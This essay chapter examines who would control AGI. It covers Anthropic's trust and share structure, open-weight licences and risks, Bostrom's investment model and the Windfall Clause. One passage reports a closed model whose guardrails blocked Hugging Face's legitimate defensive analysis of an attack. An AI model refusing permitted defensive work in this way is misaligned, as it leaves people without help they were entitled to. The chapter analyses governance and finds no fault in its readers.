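Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It is a purpose trust, which means that the trustees must pursue a stated purpose and have no particular beneficiaries. The trust shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

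The trust is meant to have five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and sitting trustees have chosen new ones since. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment, but the trustees make the decision. Terms last one year, so the trustees regularly reconsider whether each of them should stay.

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, through a single Class T share. The trustees' appointees include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They don't manage the company or set its strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing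 to do it.

To choose directors well, the trustees need to know what is happening inside the company. They can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. Both exceptions are sensible, but Morley and colleagues do not explain who decides when the two sides disagree. The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger right, because its own board decides what help it reasonably needs from the company.

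The Trust's majority of one is also fragile. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in early October that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so he would have decided a three-to-three split. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who read the prospectus for his newsletter thezvi, adds that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest. If the Trust could not fill that seat freely, it would lose its reliable majority.

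Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI. Two of the original five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by mid-2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described them as the Trust's two experts on AI safety. Later appointments include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic praised for his background in law, governance and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

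These choices can be defended. The trustees choose overseers and do not judge models themselves, and someone who has run a central bank knows a lot about resisting pressure. But the trustees have to recognise when their directors are failing, and the evidence on AI safety is technical. The directors may not be much help in interpreting it, since the two members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

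### The founders' share

Journalists have reported both that the Trust controls Anthropic's board and that the founders control the company's votes. Both are true because Anthropic has five classes of shares, whose holders vote on different things.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
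| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the Trust's majority to the founders' majority, because the two apply to different votes. Only the Trust votes on the four Class T seats. On anything else that goes to the shareholders, including the election of the other three directors, the founders' single Class F share outvotes everyone else's shares.

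New Class A shares don't reduce the 50.1%, and the founders could sell most of their own stock and still control the general vote.

According to Financial Express, each founder also holds about 1.6% of the total vote through Class A shares, which brings the seven to about 61% altogether. At the offering price, their combined holdings, including options, equal roughly 13% of the shares outstanding. Zuckerberg's position at Meta is almost the same, except that at Anthropic seven people share the power and cannot use it to choose most of the board.

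In the founders' company, each continuing founder has one vote and the majority decides, so four of the seven can direct the 50.1%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* called even a group of seven "concerningly small" and noted that Benjamin Mann, whom Anthropic says people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

If the founders can't reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, so do 60% of the founders' votes, and it passes. A serious split among the founders would therefore leave the decision to the ordinary shareholders, from whom the structure is supposed to insulate the company.

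Anthropic added the founders' share, Class F, late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found no such share in the first, which left control with the Trust. The share has no expiry date. The timing matters for credibility because the company rewrote its rules in the founders' favour just as control of it became very valuable. An innocent explanation is that once the public could buy shares, somebody had to win the general vote, and without Class F it would have been whoever could afford the most stock.

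### Who would win a dispute

If the founders and the trustees agree, nobody can outvote them. The trustees fill four board seats through the Class T share, and the founders fill three through the Class F share. The founders also have enough votes to win any general shareholder vote. An unhappy investor could sue the directors but would probably lose, because the PBC form gives directors latitude. If both groups decided to keep the benefits of AGI for Anthropic, nothing in the share structure would stop them.

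If they disagree, the winner depends on who has the right to decide.

| Decision | While the founders' share exists | After it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | The Trust (Class T) | The Trust (Class T) |
| The other three directors | The founders (Class F) | Class A shareholders |
| Releasing or delaying a model | The board, with its Class T majority | The board, with its Class T majority |
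| General shareholder resolutions | The founders (Class F) | Class A shareholders |
| Selling the company or rewriting its charter | The board and the founders, who can each refuse | The board and Class A shareholders, who can each refuse |

The board would decide any dispute over whether to release a dangerous but lucrative model, so the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three and delay the release. If one of the four wavered, the trustees could replace that director. The founders' 50.1% would be of little use, because shareholders in a Delaware company can't normally order the board to sell a product. The four directors could even dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive.

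A sale of the company would be different, since Delaware law normally requires the board to approve a merger before the shareholders vote on it. Either the board or the shareholders could therefore block a sale, and such a deadlock would protect the mission fairly well.

Dismissing a founder might also change the balance in later disputes, because only "continuing" founders vote inside their company. The Trust's directors could weaken the founders' majority by dismissing its members one at a time, but only if dismissed founders no longer count as continuing.

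In the third case, most of the founders have left. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Class F share then disappears and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. The Class A shareholders gain control of the other three seats, but the Trust keeps its four, so it would outvote both the investors and any founders still there. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need several years to win even the seats open to it.

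Anthropic described this arrangement in 2023, when it presented the Trust as its main safeguard. But Mowshowitz expects the founders' share to last well past the date by which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right, the Trust would take over after the decisions that matter most to the pledge have been made.

### Overruling the Trust

The founders have another way to win, which is to change the Trust itself. Morley and colleagues described three routes to an amendment in 2023:

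- the trustees and the shareholders agree to it;
- the trustees and Anthropic's directors agree to it, which was possible only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board;
- a supermajority of shareholders approves it, whether or not the trustees agree.

The third route matters most. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the percentages at the time, and the trust agreement is not public. The certificate of incorporation in force in early October contained no way to override the Trust without its consent, so loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

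On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. An engineer who had pledged 10,000 shares would have about ten times as many votes as a colleague who had pledged 1,000.

Critics argue that if the people the Trust supervises can abolish its powers, the Trust lasts only as long as they want it to. Anthropic replies that the arrangement is an experiment and needs a failsafe. The trustees choose their own successors and answer to no electorate, so somebody must be able to stop them if they make terrible decisions. Investors also can't use this failsafe by themselves. Google and Amazon own very large stakes but have no votes, and giving employees votes according to their charitable pledges favours people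 who stand to gain less from a higher share price.

The reply is persuasive about investors but much less so about the founders. After the offering, each founder held shares and options worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. Even a founder who gave away 80% of that would keep about $4 billion. The trustees are there partly in case money on this scale affects the founders' judgement. The employees are not an independent check, since they work for the founders. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Anthropic's staff may well feel the same loyalty to Amodei.

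The Trust can make a breach slower and more visible. Its directors could halt a release at a single meeting, while the founders would need to organise a vote, win over thousands of employees and explain why they were removing the Trust's power. That delay might prevent a reckless decision made under pressure, but it would not prevent one that the founders were willing to pursue slowly.

Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Members of the public can't, even though the trust's purpose is to benefit them.

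### The public benefit fund

The Trust protects the mission but has no money to distribute. Anthropic plans a separate public benefit fund that would own shares in the company, reportedly 5% of them, though that figure is unconfirmed. The stake would be worth about $55 billion at the offering price, based on the shares outstanding. For each $100 billion Anthropic gained in value, the fund would gain $5 billion, about a fifth of what the OpenAI Foundation's original stake would gain from the same increase at OpenAI.

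The fund's shares are Class N, so it can't vote them. When it sells them, they become ordinary Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

This avoids the conflict between the OpenAI Foundation's stake and its duty to halt dangerous models, although it looks like a weakness. Anthropic has given oversight to one body and shares to another. The trustees lose nothing by slowing the company down, and the fund can't press it to speed up. But the fund can't protect its interests if the company's directors treat it badly. Its value to the public will depend on who appoints its managers, what they may spend the money on, and whether they have to spend it by a certain date.

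The founders' personal pledges could be twice as large as the fund, since 80% of their combined holdings would be worth about $110 billion at the offering price. But these are promises by seven individuals, each of whom can choose the causes, and the public has no right to the money. Founders can also keep voting power over shares they give away. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei holds irrevocable rights to vote about 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity.

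### What the listing did for the pledge

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had set earlier in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Six companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Nearly all the shares in the public offering were new. Each founder sold about 3.4 million existing shares, worth $280 million, and must wait up to a year before selling freely.

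The listing spread the cash-flow rights only slightly. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. The offering was about 7% of the shares outstanding, so individuals received at most 1.5% of the company. Google and Amazon each hold more than $100 billion of its shares, several times what all those individuals bought combined.

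The buyers received very little control. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that they could not decide a shareholder vote or a director's election "regardless of how they vote". It also warned that the interests of the Trust and the founders might differ from the buyers', as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported.

Nasdaq's rules reduce their protection further. Because one shareholder, the Trust, elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The trustees still decide who fills their own four seats, but the Trust was created to check the founders, so it is odd that its voting power makes it easier for one of them to help pick the board.

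Anthropic's defenders can answer that investors knew all this and bought the shares anyway, at a price that presumably reflected it. Giving shareholders more votes wouldn't bring the company closer to the pledge either, because votes would be allocated by shares and most people in the world would have none. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). His promise about business pressure is more believable because investors can't vote him out. The share structure gives little support to his promise about political pressure, since a government can pressure a company without owning its stock.

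But the power that Anthropic has kept from its investors has gone to seven founders and up to five trustees, none of whom the public chose. Anthropic has promised less about this than OpenAI has, since its stated purpose is to benefit humanity, not to let humanity own or govern anything. The structure is a serious attempt to serve that purpose, and it probably resists shareholders better than any ordinary board could. Measured against the pledge, however, it would leave control of AGI with about a dozen people in one company, and the public would have to trust that they and their successors will stay as committed as Anthropic believes they are now.

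## The case for open models and many competitors

The public would need to trust Anthropic's founders and trustees less if the company published its models' weights (trained parameters), because everyone who downloaded them would keep a working copy whatever the owners later decided.

If a county health service builds its advice line on a rented model and the developer later doubles the price or withdraws the model, the service has to pay or start again. If the weights are public, the service can run the same model on its own computers or hire another company to run it, and no trustee or attorney general has to step in. The developer cannot break its promise for that one model, which is the strictest kind of credible commitment.

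Researchers can also look for faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Competitors can adapt the model instead of paying to train one from scratch, which makes it cheaper for new companies to enter the market. If several companies offer models of similar quality, customers can leave one that treats them badly, so any one company's intentions matter less.

In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that customers who can download a model need not depend on a single provider. The letter had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 by 3 August. On 22 July, a group of over 200 start-ups had warned the American government that restrictions could create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to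 The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

Many of the signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta is arguably an exception, since its best model at the time was closed. OpenAI and Google signed later, while Anthropic was still not on the list on 3 August. Signing required little of the companies, since the letter urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and no signatory promised to publish one.

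### What developers publish and what they keep

Developers make a model from training data, code, a training method and a great deal of computing power. When they call a model open, they have usually published its weights but withheld much of the rest. Outsiders can then run the model, test it and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. But they can't rebuild it, check what it learned from or easily train its successor without the data and the full method.

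The Beijing company Moonshot AI released more with its Kimi K3 model than accompanies most models. Alongside the weights, it published a detailed technical report and three of its training tools, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. But Nvidia, which also offers the model, lists even the amount of training data as undisclosed. Meta released its small Muse Glimmer model in August 2026 under a true open-source licence, but kept back the training data and code. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, pointed out that the model therefore isn't fully open source (Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

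No developer can publish computing power, which is the scarcest ingredient of all.

### What the licences allow

Anyone with a model's weights can in practice do what they like with them, but the licence determines what they may lawfully do. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. It wrote its own, more restrictive licence for its earlier Llama models, and Moonshot AI did the same for Kimi K3.

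| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.1 licence (2024) | Kimi K3 licence (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anyone | Anyone, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release need Meta's permission | Anyone, but companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year need an agreement before commercial use |
| For what | Any purpose | Purposes that Meta's acceptable-use policy allows | Any lawful purpose |
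| What users must do | Pass on the licence and notices, and mark changed files | Display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" first in the names of derived models | Pass on the notices, and display "Kimi K3" in very large commercial products |
| Whether permission can end | The copyright licence is irrevocable, but the patent licence ends for a user who sues over patents in the work | Meta can end it for any breach, and the user must then delete the model | No clause lets Moonshot withdraw it, but none makes it irrevocable |

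The MIT licence, another permissive one, is shorter than Apache 2.0. Users must keep the copyright notice and may otherwise do as they please.

The 700-million threshold in the Llama licence affected only a handful of Meta's largest rivals, but the termination clause affected many more companies. A start-up that broke the acceptable-use policy could lose the right to use a model it had built its whole business on. Meta couldn't erase the start-up's copy, but it could sue, and a company with customers and money to lose has to take that seriously. Under Apache 2.0, Meta can't withdraw permission from a user of Muse Glimmer who follows the terms, even if that user becomes its strongest competitor.

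Moonshot's restriction applies to companies that host models for other people. A bank with billions in revenue can run K3 for its own staff without asking permission. But most people will never run so large a model themselves. They will use it through a host, and Moonshot decides which large hosts may sell it. Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering the model, most at Moonshot's own price. One day's prices are weak evidence, but if open models create competition among hosts, those prices should fall.

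The terms have become stricter as the models have improved. Moonshot's licence for K2, the 2025 predecessor of K3, required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. Meta's Muse Spark Open, a much larger model than Glimmer, has a $20 million threshold for hosts, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Meta offers its strongest models, Muse Wonder, only through its own services, as Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported.

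### No promise about the next model

Meta can't take back Muse Spark Open, but nothing obliges it to publish the next version. A release passes all five questions about the pledge for the model released, but none of them for any later model, including the one that reaches AGI.

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. It did not promise to publish every model. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, wrote in an email to Elon Musk that as the company got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that the company could keep the science to itself. OpenAI published the email eight years later.

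In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months, then the full one in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Once the full model was public, outsiders could judge for themselves whether the fear had been reasonable.

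In 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through its own services and left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI was candid in giving both reasons, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have withheld these details for safety alone.

OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and released GPT-5, a closed model, two days later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, which is about 141 for the open model and 150 for GPT-5. The margins of error are wide, but the open model's lower score is not surprising, because OpenAI could give that model away and still have a stronger one to sell.

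Meta changed course more abruptly. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models wasn't its business. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg promised that new open models would follow.

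*Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reported that on 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model only five days earlier. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would come "in the next few weeks". Meta kept its promise somewhat late, publishing them about nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. But the developers who had built on Llama had no way to object in April, when Meta's best model was closed, and they would have none if Meta closed the next one.

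Both companies' behavior is understandable, because a company gives up little by publishing a model when competitors have better ones or when it has a better one itself. It gives up the most when it alone is in the lead, as the first company to reach AGI would be.

### How far behind open models are

Even if the leading company keeps its best model closed, another developer may release an open one nearly as good soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its index is 8 points, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

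Other measurements give longer lags. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this Chinese open-weight model from June 2026 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The results depend a good deal on which tests the evaluators choose.

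Kimi K3 seemed for a while to have closed the gap. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, judged that the lag had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

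The excitement was a little premature. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Kimi K3* that the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put it exactly on the trend for Chinese models. British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

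Still, K3 showed that a company outside the United States could publish a model near the frontier within two weeks of launching it. An American developer that reached AGI could not count on being the only one to have it for long, whatever it had promised. K3's release is probably the best evidence for the view that competition can keep AGI from belonging to a single company, which pledges can't do.

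It is also evidence of how much depends on a few Chinese companies. Moonshot has told investors that it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz quotes, and shareholders may ask why it gives its best product away. The American government could also cut off the supply. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would investigate whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could sanction them if so. The dispute is partly about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If developers of open models stay close to the frontier by distilling closed ones, they will find it harder to keep up with a company that stops selling access to its best model.

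That possibility matters for the four-month figure, which compares models that companies have released. A company might use AGI internally for half a year before selling it, and outsiders would not start to catch up until they knew it existed. A four-month monopoly is short if AGI changes the economy over decades, but it could be long if the company can use AGI to speed up its own research and extend the lead.

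### Who can afford to run them

The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2% of them. A user would need nine data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to store the model.

Muse Spark Open can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. It uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each fragment of text, which saves computation, but the computers still have to store all of them. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, fits on a laptop. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year. So a university with a good cluster may be a few months behind the leading developer, and someone at home nearly a year.

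Open weights let everyone use AI of the same quality, but the number of copies they can run also matters, and that depends on how many chips they have. A developer with 90,000 of those data-centre chips could hold 10,000 copies of K3, while a university with 90 could hold ten. If each copy could do the work of a skilled researcher, the developer would have a thousand times as many researchers as the university.

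Open models move some power from the companies that train models to the companies that own data centres, several of which signed the July letter. The signatories seem to recognise the problem, since they asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. They could also reply that people don't need to own chips when they can rent them from competing hosts. This is a good reply where hosts can compete freely, but the K3 and Muse Spark Open licences weaken it by making large hosts ask the developer for permission.

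### Whether open release is safe

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, and both the case for openness and the main objection to it rest on this fact. If a closed model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital networks, its developer can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and change the model overnight. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the old one stays in circulation, and anyone who can fine-tune it can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The signatories of the July letter accept that developers can't control weights they have released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

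Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the objection to open models in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026), contrasting a "controllable frontier" of closed models with a "lawless openly diffused frontier" that was catching up. He quoted a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that defenders have only "a short window" before today's best cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies sell closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones, so their warnings need independent support.

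There is some evidence that open models can help attackers. In the British and American tests, K3 helped develop attacks without refusing. TechInformed reported that it also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and the evaluators had given the model a way in. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer can't cut off someone who runs such a model on their own computer by suspending their account.

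The letter's signatories reply that closed models are dangerous too, since attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If society relies on a few of them, one failure can do enormous damage. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the attackers were OpenAI's models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, whose guardrails could not distinguish its defensive work from an attack. It then turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. A closed developer could also fix this particular problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, but the defenders would then need the developer's permission to protect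 themselves, sometimes against that developer's own models.

The reply is most convincing where attackers and defenders can use the same tool. A software company with a capable model can find and fix its own vulnerabilities before anyone attacks, though the Firefox result suggests that this race will be close. The reply is much less convincing for biological weapons. Someone who used an AI model to design a dangerous virus would have to succeed only once, while defenders with the same model would still need months to test and manufacture a vaccine. Publishing the weights would probably be reckless past some level of capability, and nobody knows where that level is.

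Advocates of openness can accept this and still ask who should decide. A company that reached AGI could decline to publish it on safety grounds, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-2, and might well be right. But it would also keep the most valuable technology in the world for itself, and if no one else had examined the model, the public could not tell whether safety was the real reason.

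## The case for public or widely spread ownership

A company that kept AGI's weights secret for safety could still share ownership of its business. It could sell shares to people in every country, or promise in advance to give away part of its profits. A government could go further and take over the laboratory, or build its own. All of these options would give the public something that open models don't, but they would put very different people in charge.

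### Letting everyone invest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal would change the least. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposed that companies develop AGI, with investors from every country free to buy their shares and a host government setting the safety rules. He thinks the world is already roughly in this position, so he mainly warns against moving away from it.

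In his fullest example, a single American company, AGI Corp, sells shares to private individuals, foreign governments and even America's strategic rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that work for all of humanity would also own a significant part of it. The American government would help the company stay ahead by subsidising it, letting it buy up its competitors and restricting their access to advanced chips.

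In the other version, several companies compete and the government favours none of them. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. A company without close rivals could stop for six months to test a dangerous model, while a company with a rival one month behind would lose its lead by doing so. But customers of a single company would have no other supplier, and the government would have helped to create the sole owner that the pledge rules out.

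Wide share ownership need not spread control, as at Meta. Bostrom suggests classes of shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each, and would let key parties such as founders hold the shares with the most votes. Suppose AGI Corp issued 900 million one-vote shares to the public and 1 million 1,000-vote shares to its founders. The founders would own about 0.1% of the company and cast 53% of the votes. Bostrom offers the vote numbers only as an illustration. He would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but a company could follow most of his model without spreading the votes.

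The host government would keep its power to block unsafe products, vet staff and halt development. It would give up the power to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Investors would have good reason to doubt such a promise, because the government could break it once AGI was worth taking. Bostrom therefore suggests ways to make a seizure less rewarding. The company could put some data centres abroad, and other countries could hold keys to those in America. For example, nine countries could each send a regular signal, and the data centres would run only while at least four signals arrived, so any six countries could shut them down by withholding theirs. Rich and powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

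These commitments are credible, but the people who can rely on them are the company's investors. A Congress that wanted to tax AGI heavily to pay for pensions would face some of the same obstacles as a president who wanted to seize it. Bostrom objects only to confiscatory taxes, and he expects governments to tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens. Shareholders and legislators would probably disagree about which taxes are confiscatory.

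### Why Bostrom prefers investment to nationalisation

Part of Bostrom's case is about fairness. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, the worldwide coefficient for AGI ownership would be about 0.96, because the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere would own nothing. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which makes the stock market slightly less unequal on this measure than an American public project.

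The comparison is ingenious but is weak evidence. It assumes that ownership of AI companies follows the same pattern as share ownership in general, whereas Anthropic's seven founders alone own a large stake in their company. It also assumes that a nationalised laboratory would share nothing with foreigners. And a single number doesn't show who gains. Consider a cleaner in Ohio and a farmer in Bihar, neither of whom owns shares. The cleaner would do better under nationalisation, but the farmer would get nothing directly from either form of ownership.

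Bostrom's practical arguments are better. Company law and property rights already exist and courts know how to apply them, while a new public body would need years of negotiation. Investors would supply the money. A rival government that owned part of AGI Corp might also feel a little less need to race against it, though he admits this would not be enough at present to make any rival give up.

The obvious objection is that people need money to invest. If the share price rises tenfold, a family that invested $1,000 gains $9,000, while a fund that invested $1 billion gains $9 billion. A family with no savings gains nothing, and it may well depend most on wages from work that AGI could replace.

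Bostrom replies that people in poor countries would have even less influence over a private company that chose its own investors, or over a project that belonged to the American government. He adds that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on their behalf and let them vote on how to use the shareholder power. This is a good reply if somebody can pay for the shares. At the offering price, 1% of Anthropic was worth about $11 billion, roughly Malawi's annual economic output.

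Rich states can already buy stakes in frontier AI companies. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the end of its first day on the Nasdaq. MGX had bought some of its Anthropic stock in a private round that valued the company at $380 billion, roughly a third of its value at the offering price. Someone who bought at that day's opening price of $111.50 was down 13% by the close, at $97.17. One day's trading is weak evidence about the long run, but anyone who buys at the market price is already paying for much of what investors expect AGI to earn, and the gains up to that point belong to earlier investors.

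Bostrom also considers whether ownership would matter if AGI made its owners unimaginably rich. A single, slightly generous owner might then provide lavishly for everyone alive by giving away 0.1% of their wealth. He doesn't rely on this argument, partly because nobody knows how people would behave after such a change. A company could, however, make such giving an obligation while the wealth is still hypothetical.

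### A promise to give away extreme profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that a company commit by contract, before it had any serious prospect of extreme profits, to donate a rising share of them for the benefit of humanity. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way between voluntary giving and taxation, and adds that sharing profits would acknowledge the people whose work and creativity went into the training data.

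O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that ordinary growth and inflation don't trigger the clause. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product;
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%;
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10%;
- 50% on anything above 10%.

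If the world economy is $100 trillion, a round figure somewhat below the real one, a company that earns $2 trillion in a year owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% of the next $900 billion ($9 billion), and 20% of the last $1 trillion ($200 billion). It pays a total of $209 billion.

| Annual profit | Owed under the clause | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
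| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5% |
| $5 trillion | $809 billion | 16.2% |
| $10 trillion | $1,809 billion | 18.1% |

Under the clause, a company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar it earns, so it never has a reason to earn less. OpenAI, which is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, would owe nothing. Even a company that earned $1 trillion would give away less than 1%. The clause is meant for extraordinary profits and would do little if the AI industry were merely very profitable.

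O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall than a contractual clause. But a clause needs only one company's signature, not a majority in a legislature, and it can send money abroad, which national taxes mostly don't. They also suggest that the contract could reduce the payment if taxes and donations together became unreasonable.

They leave open who would distribute the money. They want distributors to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies, but these aims can conflict. A company might happily sign a clause that let its own foundation spend the $209 billion, while many people would think this left the company with too much power.

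### Moving the profits somewhere else

The more a company owes under a contract, the more reason it has to avoid paying. Suppose the company with $2 trillion in profits moves $1.5 trillion of them to a sister company that has not signed the contract. Only the remaining $500 billion would count, and the payment would fall from $209 billion to $4 billion.

| What the company does | Profit that counts | Total owed |
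|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the profit | $2 trillion | $209 billion |
| Moves $1.5 trillion to a sister company that has not signed | $500 billion | $4 billion |
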